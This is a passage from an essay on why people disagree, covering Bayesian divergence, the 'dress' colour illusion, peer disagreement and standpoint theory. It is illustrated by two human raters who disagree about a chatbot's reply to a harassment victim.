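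If Malik's density follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same comparison gives a ratio of about 400. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio is over 20 billion, and he agrees with Nora almost completely. In general, disagreement persists when densities fall as a power of the distance and disappears when they fall exponentially or faster. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the slower decline arises naturally when people are unsure of their own model. For example, uncertainty about the spread of a bell curve can produce a curve with slower-falling tails. Even then, a large lasting gap requires quite different expectations. If Malik had expected 62% and 38%, he would have ended up at 0.99.

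Two people may also agree for a long time before their opinions diverge. Early reports show the proportion only roughly, and people with similar expectations interpret a rough proportion in much the same way. Their differences matter once they know the proportion precisely. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the doubts are small enough, the two people's opinions stay very close through a long middle period.

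None of this explains where people get their expectations. Acemoglu and colleagues, like Nielsen and Stewart, model shared evidence, not private histories. Their work suggests but does not show that a person's history determines what they take a signal to indicate. Ines learned what an apology could mean from a man who kept apologising. If that is why she and Paul disagree, showing them more apologies will not help. They would need to know what happened to other women who answered such men, because that is evidence about what apologies indicate.

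### A private history in the laboratory

In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave 48 students, who played in groups of six, something like a very short private history. In each game, the students judged whether an urn came from Group 1 or Group 2. Every urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of white and black balls, and three of the four balls in each compartment were the same colour.

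| | Mostly white | Mostly black |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly green | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Mostly red | Group 2 | Group 1 |

Knowing about one compartment is therefore useless without knowing about the other. Each student first saw one ball from the red and green compartment in private, and then all six saw the same 14 draws. In half of the 24 games, the shared draws came only from the white and black compartment. Suppose those draws show that this compartment is mostly white. Before seeing them, no student had a reason to prefer either group. Now a student who first saw a green ball is 75% confident of Group 1, and one who first saw a red ball is 75% confident of Group 2, even though they agree about every ball they have seen together.

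As the theory predicts, disagreement became more frequent in these games as the draws went on. In the other 12 games, the shared draws came from both compartments, and disagreement became less frequent. The students had a common prior, because they all knew what the four urns contained and that the experimenters chose among them at random. Their different first draws alone made them interpret the later ones differently.

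The students bet on the two groups after every draw. At the end of each game, they saw the total bets that all six had placed and could bet once more. If they had all reasoned perfectly and known this about each other, the totals should have ended any disagreement, for the reasons Aumann gave. But in 9 of the 24 games they still disagreed. On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice as much weight as other people's.

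Much of this came from about a fifth of the students, who had favoured one group after the first draw, when they had no reason to. They gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's. Students who had bet correctly after the first draw gave their own bets about 50% more weight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The majority of bets favoured the right group in 21 of the 24 games, so students who ignored other people's bets were usually missing good information.

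In this experiment, the private evidence was a single colour, which a student could have fully passed on by naming it. Ines cannot fully pass on her memory of how the messages changed, so her disagreement with Paul could last even if both were better than these students at learning from other people.

### The limits of Bayesian divergence

Bayes' rule prevents people from diverging in every way at once. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows which kinds of divergence are possible when people agree on how probable the evidence is under each complete description of the world. In one example, two people (call them Lena and Hugo) consider whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. Lena assigns probability 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both issues, 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both, and 1/4 to each mixture, so she assigns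 5/8 to the liberal answer on each issue. Hugo's views are the mirror image, so he assigns it 3/8.

They then learn that the correct answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. Both rule out the mixed pairs, so on each issue Lena's probability for the liberal answer rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and Hugo's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Danenberg proves that this divergence can persist under unlimited evidence. With two issues and two possible answers each, learning that the answers go together in this way is essentially the only evidence that can permanently push people apart on both issues.

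But Lena and Hugo have moved in the same direction on the combinations. Both are now more confident that conservative policies are best on both issues. Lena's probability rose from 1/8 to 1/4, and Hugo's from 3/8 to 3/4. Both are also more confident that liberal policies are best on both. With unlimited evidence, everyone's probability rises for each description that the evidence leaves open and falls to zero for the rest. Even a single piece of evidence must move everyone the same way on at least two descriptions, the one that made the evidence most probable and the one that made it least probable. A survey that asked about each issue separately would not show these shared movements. Danenberg argues that if people also moved apart on combinations of issues, their disagreement would be harder to explain as rational learning.

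Ines and Paul disagree about how likely each kind of man is to apologize, so these limits do not apply to them directly. The limits would apply if we included what apologies indicate in the description of the world, as a second question on which they start with different opinions.

### Can people foresee their own drift?

Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that these models leave out a puzzling fact about real opinions, which is that people can often foresee which way their own views will move. Someone who follows Bayes' rule in the standard way cannot, because their present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. In Dorst's example, someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time, so they give heads a probability of 0.6. If they see heads, their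 probability that the coin is fair will fall to 0.417, and if they see tails, it will rise to 0.625. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.5, their starting probability.

Dorst contrasts this with Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to form some. Nathan can't be sure that going to a liberal university would make him more liberal, since in one study 30.3% of students became more liberal and 16.8% became more conservative. Dorst therefore considers the claim that "abortion is wrong" and "guns increase safety" are either both true or both false. Nathan gives each statement a probability of 0.5 and sees no connection between them, so he also gives this claim a probability of 0.5.

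Nathan knows that most people with strong political opinions accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he thinks he is at least 40% likely to become at least 70% confident that both are true, and at least 40% likely to become at least 70% confident that both are false. His average future probability for "both or neither" is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, but his current probability is 0.5. Lena and Hugo moved apart when they learned something similar, that the answers on two issues go together. A standard Bayesian who expected to become more confident that the answers go together would already be more confident of it.

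One might object that Nathan should have seen a connection between the claims from the start, since the same people so often believe both. Dorst answers with a more general proof that holds whatever connection Nathan sees at first. It assumes that Nathan does not expect to see the claims later as more opposed than he does now, and that he expects his confidence in the two to rise or fall together. Both assumptions seem plausible for someone in Nathan's position. But the argument counts against Bayesian explanations only if his future opinions will be reasonable responses to evidence. If he expects just to copy his classmates, he has no reason to adopt their opinions in advance.

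The objection is consistent with the idea that experience divides people. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* accepts that different lived experiences can lead Bayesians to disagree persistently, and that an outsider who knows more than they do may predict how. The standard models can therefore accommodate the finding by Kumar and colleagues that people who have been harassed are more likely to call a comment toxic. The problem arises when people can foresee their own change of mind. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford, and he had no opinion on a certain philosophical distinction. Most students at Oxford accepted it and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could predict what he would come to think at either place, even though his choice of Oxford was no evidence about the distinction.

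Dorst argues that drift of this kind can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people can't be sure how they should respond to it. Suppose someone has to judge whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed into a word. If they find a word, they know the answer, but if they don't, they may have missed one, so their confidence that there is a word should fall only a little. Over many such puzzles, their average confidence will predictably rise, even though they can expect each search to make them more accurate. Reading a message for signs of a threat may be similar. If Ines spots a threat, she can be fairly sure of it, but if she finds none, she may still wonder whether she missed one.

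## Can past experience change what people perceive in the same object?

In the Bayesian models, people take in the same evidence and then disagree about how much it shows. Ines might instead say she disagrees with Paul because the man's apology read like a threat to her straight away, before she had weighed anything. If experience can change how something looks or sounds, people can disagree about what the evidence is as well as about what it means.

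Vision scientists have studied this possibility with a photograph of a dress taken in February 2015 (Wallisch, 2017, *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*). Once the photograph was online, some people saw a blue dress with black lace and others saw a white dress with gold lace, even when they were looking at the same screen.

### Two colours from one image

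Most explanations of the dress start from colour constancy, the ability to see an object's colour as roughly the same when the light changes. White paper reflects yellowish light under an old-fashioned bulb and bluish light in the shade, but it looks white in both places. For each part of the spectrum,

light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share that the surface reflects.

The eye receives only the product of a surface's reflectance and the light falling on it. To work out the surface's colour, the visual system has to estimate that light and discount it. People do this automatically and rarely notice.

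As a made-up example of how one image can then give two colours, suppose the body of the dress sends 60 units of blue light and 40 of yellow to the eye, and the lace sends 20 of blue and 30 of yellow. One viewer assumes the light in the shop is dim and bluish (75 units of blue and 50 of yellow), and another assumes it is bright and yellowish (100 of blue and 200 of yellow).

| Part of the dress | Share of blue and yellow reflected, if the light is dim and bluish | Share of blue and yellow reflected, if the light is bright and yellowish |
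|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.8 and 0.8, so white | 0.6 and 0.2, so blue |
| Lace | 0.27 and 0.6, so gold | 0.2 and 0.15, so nearly black |

Both viewers correctly infer the dress's colours from the light they assume. Most photographs contain enough clues to rule out one of the two kinds of light, but Wallisch points out that the top of this photograph suggests daylight and the bottom suggests artificial light. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, add that the dress's colours vary from blue to yellow, as daylight does, so a tint could belong to either the cloth or the light. When other researchers shifted all the colours away from that range, the disagreement disappeared.

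### Does the assumed light predict the colour?

In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe the dress in their own words and to pick out its colours from a full range. Of these, 57% described it as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, and 11% as blue and brown. The colours they picked formed three clusters that matched these descriptions, so people were not just using different words for the same colours.

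Wallisch surveyed 13,417 people online, some in 2015 and the rest a year later. People who thought the dress was in shadow, where light is bluish, were more likely to see white and gold than people who thought it was not. The gap was about 20 percentage points in the first survey and 40 in the second. *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street* (Martinovic, 2019) similarly found that people who saw white and gold were more likely to think the light came from behind the dress.

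Two smaller studies measured the relationship in finer detail. Witzel and colleagues had 31 people adjust a disk on a screen to match the dress, and then to match the light they thought was falling on it. The bluer they took the light to be, the less blue they saw in the dress, with a correlation of −0.39 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect one). Leaving out outliers strengthened the correlation to −0.72, which Witzel and colleagues prefer because some people may have matched the light in the background by mistake. But Aston and Hurlbert (2017), in *What #theDress reveals about the role of illumination priors in color perception*, tested 32 people in a similar way and also found a correlation of about −0.39, without leaving out outliers. A correlation of that size accounts for about 15% of the variation in the colours people matched.

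These correlations don't show whether assumptions about the light shape the colours people see or the reverse. Someone who sees a white dress might conclude that it is in shadow. Experiments that change the apparent light are more informative. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the dress into scenes with obviously bluish or yellowish light, and most of the 1,127 people who saw them reported the colours expected under that light. Witzel and colleagues object that a yellow or blue background can tint an object by contrast alone. They made their own scenes, in which contrast would have pushed the colours the opposite way, and showed one to each of 20 people before the original photograph. What people saw in the original tended to follow the scene they had just seen. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, scrambled the image to reduce the clues to the light, and the difference between the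 two groups of viewers shrank. Together, the surveys and experiments give good reason to think that assumptions about the light help determine the colour people see.

### Does a person's history set the assumption?

Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggested that people expect the kind of light they have seen most. Older people and women are more likely to be early risers, who presumably see more daylight, and both groups were somewhat more likely to see the dress as white and gold. Men's odds of seeing white and gold instead of blue and black were 0.75 times women's. The researchers presented this explanation as a hypothesis and did not measure anyone's exposure to daylight. They also acknowledged that people might all expect similar light but differ in what they expect of other things in the scene.

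Wallisch tested the hypothesis by asking people whether they were larks, who get up and go to bed early, or owls, who stay up late under artificial light. Larks were more likely than owls to see white and gold, and strong larks were more likely to do so than mild ones. If past experience affects perception through assumptions about the light, owls should also be more likely to think the light in the photograph was artificial. They were, but only slightly. Among the roughly 3,300 people who had an opinion about the light, Wallisch's test statistic implies an association of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

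Aston and Hurlbert used a standard questionnaire about sleeping habits. Morning types tended to match the dress with brighter, whiter colours (correlation 0.34) and the light with darker, bluer ones (−0.32), according to *Using an illumination discrimination paradigm to investigate the role of illumination priors* (Aston, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study. Both correlations were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Older participants tended to be morning types and also saw a whiter dress, so in a sample of 32 it is hard to tell whether the difference came from the light people had lived in or from something else about getting older.

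Witzel and colleagues doubt that a lifelong habit is involved. They asked people to adjust a plain disk until it looked grey. Someone who habitually expects bluish light should discount some blue everywhere, so a slightly bluish disk should look grey to them. But these settings were almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with the colours people saw in the dress. The researchers concluded that people settle on an assumption about the lighting while interpreting this particular photograph.

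Aston and Hurlbert also found no relationship when everyone adjusted a disk of the same brightness. When they set the disk to the brightness each person had chosen for the body of the dress, they found a correlation of −0.42. They infer that a test at one fixed brightness can miss a real habit. But the brightness each person chose depended on how they already saw the dress, so the correlation doesn't establish a general habit either.

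Wallisch cites a twin study that attributed about a third of the variation to genetics and the rest to the environment. The environmental share could include past experience, such as years of early mornings, but it also includes influences such as the screen on which someone first saw the picture. Sleeping habits are a crude measure of the light a person has seen, so the true effect of past experience could be larger than these studies suggest. So far, the evidence that assumed light affects the colour people see is much stronger than the evidence that their past determines what light they assume.

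### Making people disagree on purpose

Because an explanation of one strange photograph may have been tailored to it, Wallisch and Karlovich (2019), in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, used the idea to design new images that should divide people. They photographed pink Crocs, a brand of plastic clog, under greenish light chosen to make the shoes reflect nearly grey light. The shoes were worn with white socks, which took on the colour of the light. Viewers who assume that such socks are white can infer that the light is green, discount it and see pink shoes. Viewers who think the socks are green have no reason to correct for the light, so they should see grey or green shoes.

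The images divided people as intended. About 98% of the 5,762 people in the analysis agreed on the colour of the shoes in ordinary light. In the most evenly divided picture under coloured light, four answers each came from more than 10% of viewers. People who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely as others to see the shoes as pink. People's answers were also consistent across pictures. In another picture of the same shoes, 18% of all viewers saw pink, compared with 86% of those who had seen pink in the evenly divided picture.

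Wallisch and Karlovich conclude from this that, in general, substantial uncertainty combined with differing assumptions produces disagreement. Both conditions are necessary. In ordinary light, people's different beliefs about socks made no difference, and if everyone had assumed the socks were white, the green light would have misled few of them.

The 12-fold difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because viewers reported the colour of the socks just after the colour of the shoes, and both answers could come from a single impression of the whole scene. To test whether the socks are responsible, Wallisch and Karlovich suggest showing the shoes with socks that do not reflect the coloured light, but they had not yet done this. The evidence about experience was again weak. People who wore white tube socks were more likely to see the socks as white and the shoes as pink, but the researchers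 say the effects were too small for them to claim to understand where the assumption comes from. They also suggest that the rule explains political polarisation, but a survey about shoes cannot establish this.

### Differing assumptions and differing sensitivity

Two people may also perceive an object differently because one detects something the other misses. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two kinsmen of Sancho Panza who judge a cask of wine. One says it is good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also likes it but notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

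The kinsmen had more sensitive palates than the people who laughed, which gave them evidence the others lacked. A better palate would have given the others the same evidence. In the argument over the dress, both groups see the bluish tint but disagree about whether it comes from the cloth or the light, so sharper eyesight would not settle it. In Bayesian terms, they assign different likelihood ratios to the same signal.

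Real cases can involve both. In *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, Rabin, Houser and colleagues (2016) examined a yellow pigment at the centre of the retina that absorbs some blue light before it is detected. People with more of it were more likely to see white and gold, though Wallisch calls the effect modest. The eyes of two viewers who differ in this way send different signals, whatever the viewers assume about the shop.

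The distinction affects how a company should handle a disagreement. If Paul misses signs of danger that Ines notices, the company has a reason to trust her label more, or to train him. If they notice the same signs but make different assumptions about the man, the company needs to know whose assumptions are more accurate.

### What the key and the garment could prove

In Hume's story, the key on a leather thong at the bottom of the cask convinced people because they could find it without relying on anyone's palate. The kinsmen's descriptions were also specific enough to be wrong, whereas "not quite right" would have fitted almost anything found there. Everyone also accepted that a key on a thong would explain the tastes of iron and leather. Hume adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove.

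The color of the dress could be checked too, since anyone who sees the garment in ordinary daylight can tell that it is blue and black. But *Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants* (Aston, Denisova and colleagues, 2020) showed that viewers can disagree about the color of even the real dress under suitably chosen lights.

But the garment is weaker evidence than the key. The kinsmen were unlikely to have named leather and iron by luck. People who saw blue and black assumed something about the light that happened to be right in this shop, and the same assumption would mislead them about a white dress photographed in the shade. Finding out whose assumptions are better in general would require testing both groups on many ambiguous photographs of objects whose colours are known.

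Learning the garment's true colour does not necessarily change what people see, either. In Wallisch's surveys, people who already knew the true colour were more likely to see it, and most of those whose perception later changed went from white and gold to blue and black. But many people who accept that the garment is blue still see white in the picture.

Many judgments that raters make can't be settled by inspecting an object like the garment. Whether writing back tends to bring more messages is a factual question that researchers could study by following up women who did and did not reply. But there may be no fact that could settle whether the chatbot's answer is too cold.

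### From colours to judgments of harm and quality

A chatbot conversation can be ambiguous in much the same way as the photograph. The woman's message includes little about the man's motives, so Ines and Paul have to infer them, perhaps without noticing. They could then both report their impressions of the reply sincerely and still disagree. They might also give the same labels if asked again. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 people a few days later, only three said that the dress had changed colour. If raters' first impressions are as stable, some of their disagreements will be lasting differences rather than errors. The results from the scenes with obvious lighting suggest that raters might agree more if they had more context, such as how the man had reacted to earlier replies.

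The dress is a limited comparison for rater disagreement because images like it are extremely rare, while raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. Wallisch and Karlovich note that people take over a trillion photographs a year, of which only a handful are known to divide viewers over colour in this way. Many of the splits that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined came down to length or layout, and these can be explained without hidden assumptions of the kind involved in the dress.

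The assumptions also seem to apply only to similar things. How people saw the Crocs strongly predicted how they saw another ambiguous shoe, but barely predicted how they saw the dress. Similarly, Ines's history might affect how she reads a message from a persistent man without affecting how she reads insults or medical advice.

Research on raters gives only indirect support for the idea that past experience changes perception. Kumar and colleagues found a link between having been harassed and toxicity ratings, but people who had been harassed may have perceived the comments differently or only drawn a different conclusion from what they read. Munir and colleagues found that a short conversation about raters' own connection to the theme affected harm ratings more than relevant experience did. That fits better with Witzel and colleagues' view that people form assumptions on the spot, influenced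 by what they have just seen, than with a fixed habit built up over years.

Unlike judgments about the colour of a dress, judgments of harm also involve values, and raters can give reasons for them. A person who sees the dress as white and gold can say little more than that it looks that way. But Ines can tell Paul that the apologies she received usually came just before more messages, and he can ask how often that happened and whether this man is similar.

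## What can people who lack an experience learn from those who have had it?

Ines can give Paul some of her reasons, but she may also feel sure that this man is dangerous without being able to say why. In 1996 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen raised a similar problem about his own beliefs. He thinks free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Another philosopher, David Lewis, thought the two were compatible. Van Inwagen considered Lewis formidably intelligent and was certain Lewis understood every argument on the subject, so he could not attribute the disagreement to ignorance or poor reasoning.

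In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?*, van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked. The insight would have to be incommunicable, since he had already done all he could to communicate it. He made the same guess about his political opinions. He was more confident that his beliefs had some justification than that he had identified what it was, partly because he did not want to give up nearly all his philosophical opinions.

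In a later essay, *We're Right. They're Wrong* (2010), he gave everyday examples of evidence that people cannot pass on. He sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and he can't explain how. Mathematicians are often sure of a result before they can prove it. These examples are persuasive because people can check them. His wife can say whether she is angry, and mathematicians often find the proof later. If a person's unexplained hunches usually turn out right, other people have a reason to trust the next one. Hunches about free will have no such record, because nobody can check whether they are right.

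Van Inwagen came to find it hard to believe that he had a special insight. He holds many opinions that able philosophers reject. If he explained being right every time by a single quirk of his brain, he would in effect be claiming to have a better mind than his opponents. If he explained it by a different quirk each time, it would be a remarkable coincidence that he had them all. He ended the essay unwilling to give up his beliefs, though he could not answer the argument that he should.

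### Can the other side say the same?

Lewis could have claimed an incommunicable insight too. Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window at a university lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can give the other their visual experience, but once they have talked, each knows what the other seems to see. Feldman thinks both should suspend judgment, because neither has any reason to think that the other is the one with the problem. He thinks the same of an atheist and a theist who each find their own view obviously right.

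His argument relies on the principle that "evidence of evidence is evidence". Someone who learns that another person has evidence for a claim gets some evidence for it, even without learning what that evidence is. Suppose two suspects, Lefty and Righty, can't both be guilty, and one detective has a strong case against Lefty while another has an equally strong case against Righty. Once each detective hears that the other has a case, she would be wrong to favour her own just because she found it.

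Gideon Rosen, whom Feldman quotes, disagrees. Someone might meet a person who prizes cruelty, think hard about that person's outlook, and still find it obvious that cruelty is wrong. Rosen thinks this sense of obviousness gives them a reason to keep their belief, even if the other person is justified in thinking otherwise. Feldman replies that a conviction that survives such a meeting is more a sign of stubbornness than anything else. His reply is hard to reject if the two people are equally good judges of cruelty, but Rosen's example is convincing largely because few readers would accept that they are.

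In *Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010), Earl Conee asks whether knowing about someone's insight supports a claim as strongly as having the insight oneself. One student might find a claim about parts and wholes intuitively true, while an equally able student doesn't but knows that her classmate does. Conee writes that it would be "quite mysterious" if this knowledge always supported the claim less than the intuition itself, no matter how good the second student's reasons were for believing that her classmate had it. This favours Feldman's view. But Conee also argues that the students could reasonably differ if a trusted professor had told them that an intuition is evidence only for the person who has it. The second student would then have a reason to discount her classmate's intuition, even if the professor was wrong.

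Conee also gives an example in which evidence of evidence is worth very little. A prankster leaves Jones's coffee mug in a room to make Smith think that Jones has been there. Anyone who knows about the prank knows that Smith has evidence of a visit from Jones, but also that this evidence is worthless. So when Paul learns that Ines has a strong feeling about the man, he needs to ask how reliable such feelings are.

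The premise *We each have insights* is also more complicated than it looks. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) includes the objection that people with different starting points will usually disagree about what the evidence is and how to weigh it, so it is unrealistic to expect them to share all their evidence in religious disputes. Feldman had argued that people can discuss their starting points too, and that they need a reason to prefer their own. Ines may have such a reason if her starting point comes from what happened to her.

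### When only one person has had the experience

Feldman accepts that people with vastly different experience are not peers and can reasonably believe different things. In one of his examples, Early and Late both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, while Late stays up and sees a revised forecast of a dry day. When Late mentions this in the morning, Early should presumably just accept the newer forecast rather than compromise, because Early knows nothing relevant that Late doesn't.

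Paul is like Early in one respect. He has never been harassed, which is different from having written back to a harasser who then stopped. But he does have the impression that nothing in the man's message is threatening. The value of that impression depends on how likely he would be to notice a threat if there were one. Someone with good eyesight who looked at the lawn would almost certainly notice the dean if he were there, so seeing nobody is strong evidence that he isn't.

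Suppose, using made-up figures, that Ines and Paul would each see a threat in 90% of messages from dangerous men and in 10% of messages from harmless ones. If Ines sees a threat in a man's message, the likelihood ratio for his being dangerous is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If Paul sees no threat in it, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the two impressions as independent multiplies the odds by both ratios and returns to even odds, as Feldman would expect.

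Now suppose that Paul, who has never had to look out for such signs, would notice only 30% of the dangerous men. He would see no threat in 70% of dangerous men and 90% of harmless ones, so his seeing no threat multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. Together, the two impressions multiply the odds by 7, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the man is dangerous. If Ines and Paul both accept these rates, both should accept that figure, so her impression can change his mind even though she can't explain it.

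Experience can also make someone a worse judge. If Ines's history led her to see a threat in 45% of messages from harmless men, her impression would have a ratio of only 2, and the probability would fall to 0.61. She might not be able to tell that this had happened. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes a related difficulty called the Parity Problem, in which each person in a long disagreement with a recognised peer may realise that things would seem just the same if they were the mistaken one. Ines has evidence that Paul lacks, but we could find out how reliable either of them is only by comparing their impressions with what the men went on to do.

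### What only experience can teach

The best-known argument that experience teaches something beyond any description comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), he imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later rejected the argument.

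David Lewis, van Inwagen's opponent on free will, argued in *What Experience Teaches* that Mary gains new abilities rather than learning a new fact. She can now remember and imagine seeing red, and recognise the experience when she has it again. Jackson and Lewis drew opposite conclusions about the nature of the mind, but both accepted that more lessons in the black-and-white room would not have given Mary what she gains by leaving it.

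Mary's case also shows how much a person can know without the experience. Before she leaves the room, she can predict which objects other people will call red and explain why people disagree about the color of the dress. Most people who have seen red all their lives could not explain that disagreement. Ines is in nearly the opposite position, since she knows what being harassed is like but has seen only what one man did.

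The philosopher L. A. Paul applies a similar idea to major decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if people learn something from it that they could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. Having a first child may do both. People deciding whether to have one cannot work out how good it would be for them by imagining it, and they may want different things afterwards. They could learn from a survey how satisfied most parents are, but not what being a parent would be like for them. Critics have replied that reports from similar people can be a good enough basis for the choice. They seem right about predicting satisfaction, though they concede that the reports leave something out.

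Ines can tell Paul, the rater, whether writing back brought her more messages, and he could learn more about this from a survey of many women. She would find it much harder to convey what waiting for the next message was like. If she says that she slept with the lights on for months, he can infer that the waiting was very bad, but he may still give it too little weight when he decides whether a risk is worth taking.

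Ines may have learned from experience to recognise threatening messages, without being able to list what she looks for. But other people may be able to learn this too, by practising on examples and finding out whether they were right. Medical students learn to read X-rays this way without having had the illnesses they are looking for.

The label "harmful" depends on how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be. Facts and practice can improve Paul's judgment of the likelihood. His lack of experience is harder to overcome when he judges how bad the outcome would be.

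### Standpoint theory

Anyone might be unlucky enough to meet a persistent harasser, but many experiences depend on a person's place in society. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock developed from ideas in Marx, is about what people can learn from such experiences. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, sets it out as three theses:

- Knowledge is socially situated: people's social identity and material circumstances affect what they experience, and so what they are in a position to know.
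- Some socially disadvantaged positions give people an epistemic advantage, meaning that they are better placed to know certain things.
- A standpoint is an achievement. People reach it by examining their experience critically, usually together, and working out how power affects what they and others believe.

Toole gives the example of a contractor without a disability who is hired to make a city block accessible. Disabled people are likely to know more than the contractor about which features of the block cause trouble. This advantage is limited to particular questions, so they don't necessarily know more about other things, such as the block's drains.

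Toole explains epistemic advantage by contrasting it with being a peer. On her definition, a person has an epistemic advantage over someone else if they have more evidence or are better at reasoning from it. Suppose two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. If one of them has drunk too much wine, or guessed without looking at the bill, the other is better placed to get the right answer.

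Toole argues that disadvantage can help in both ways. People who experience sexism have more evidence of it, and they may develop a habit of noticing it. They also often have to anticipate how more powerful people will see a situation, while powerful people have less need to do the same for them. So they plausibly tend to be better judges of sexism. But her definition is too generous, because someone with more evidence may reason from it badly and be right less often. Toole accepts that people can misunderstand their own oppression if they have absorbed the beliefs that justify it. Ines, for example, might have concluded that the man kept writing because she had not been polite enough.

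This is why a standpoint takes work. Toole describes consciousness-raising, in which people meet, compare their experiences and look for patterns. If Ines met other women whose harassers had apologised and then sent more messages, she would have more evidence than her own case could give her, and a reason to stop blaming herself and to treat later apologies as a warning.

Toole compares consciousness-raising to medical training. A patient who reads in their file that they have anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face may think of panic attacks, while a doctor reading the same file infers high blood pressure. Consciousness-raising similarly gives people concepts that help them notice things. Someone who has the concept of colorism, prejudice against people with darker skin, is more likely to notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned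 ones. Someone with a feminist standpoint might recognise sexual harassment where another person sees harmless flirtation.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the theory. A doctor can test the diagnosis by measuring the patient's blood pressure, but people who disagree about whether a remark was harassment may also disagree about what would show who is wrong. Toole acknowledges that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint. If we identified these people by their conclusions, we could not then cite their standpoint as a reason to trust those conclusions. The theory is easier to test on questions with an observable answer, such as whether a certain kind of apology is usually followed by more messages.

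### Can outsiders gain the same understanding?

Toole concludes that membership of a disadvantaged group is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a standpoint. Outsiders may never feel what oppression is like, but they can get evidence of it by listening and observing. Some standpoint theorists disagree. Sharon Crasnow writes that marginalisation is necessary, though not sufficient, for the epistemic privilege that comes with a standpoint.

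Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, shows that a requirement like Crasnow's leads to a conclusion she thinks is false and politically harmful. If only members of a disadvantaged group can achieve its standpoint, and people without the standpoint cannot understand important facts about the group's oppression, then outsiders cannot understand those facts whatever they do. She considers this harmful because it gives privileged people an excuse for ignorance, since nobody can blame them for failing to learn what they could not have known.

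Her counterexample involves two white American feminists, Susan Brownmiller and Gerda Lerner. In 1975 Brownmiller published an influential book arguing that rape is a means of social control. Angela Davis criticised her for relying on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. But Lerner had already attacked this myth in 1972 and explained how it was connected to a similar myth about Black women. So being white may have made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but it didn't make it inevitable.

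One outsider's success refutes the claim that outsiders can never understand, but it doesn't show how often they do. Lerner also wrote that Black women had seen the connection "very clearly" and had been among the first to fight lynching. Her case therefore suggests that outsiders can learn from people who have had the experience, but not that they can understand it without their help.

Tilton agrees that disadvantage makes a standpoint easier to reach. People in disadvantaged positions face the pressures that keep them in their roles, find that stereotypes do not fit what they know about themselves, and have more to gain from understanding what is wrong. But she insists that a social position provides only a perspective, and that reaching a standpoint requires study and reflection.

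Tilton uses the distinction between a standpoint and a perspective to argue against Quill Kukla, who cites disabled people's knowledge of the limitations of buildings as a standpoint advantage. Kukla thinks that others cannot acquire such knowledge just by being told. Tilton replies that it takes almost no work to acquire, so it belongs to a perspective. Kukla may be right that a description cannot replace the experience of using a badly designed building, but an architect who has never had that experience can still learn which doors to widen.

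Outsiders can also overestimate what they have learned. Mariana Ortega describes "loving, knowing ignorance" among well-meaning white feminists who read and cite women of colour but still misunderstand them. She recommends a much more demanding approach, including learning people's language, taking part in their activities and listening to their own interpretations of their lives. Tilton worries that few people have time for this. She argues that standpoints come in degrees, and that people who read, talk to members of the group and question stereotypes tend to understand more than people who do none of this. That seems likely, but if Ortega is right, a little study could increase people's confidence faster than their understanding. Tilton admits that it is hard to judge whether anyone, insider or outsider, has done enough.

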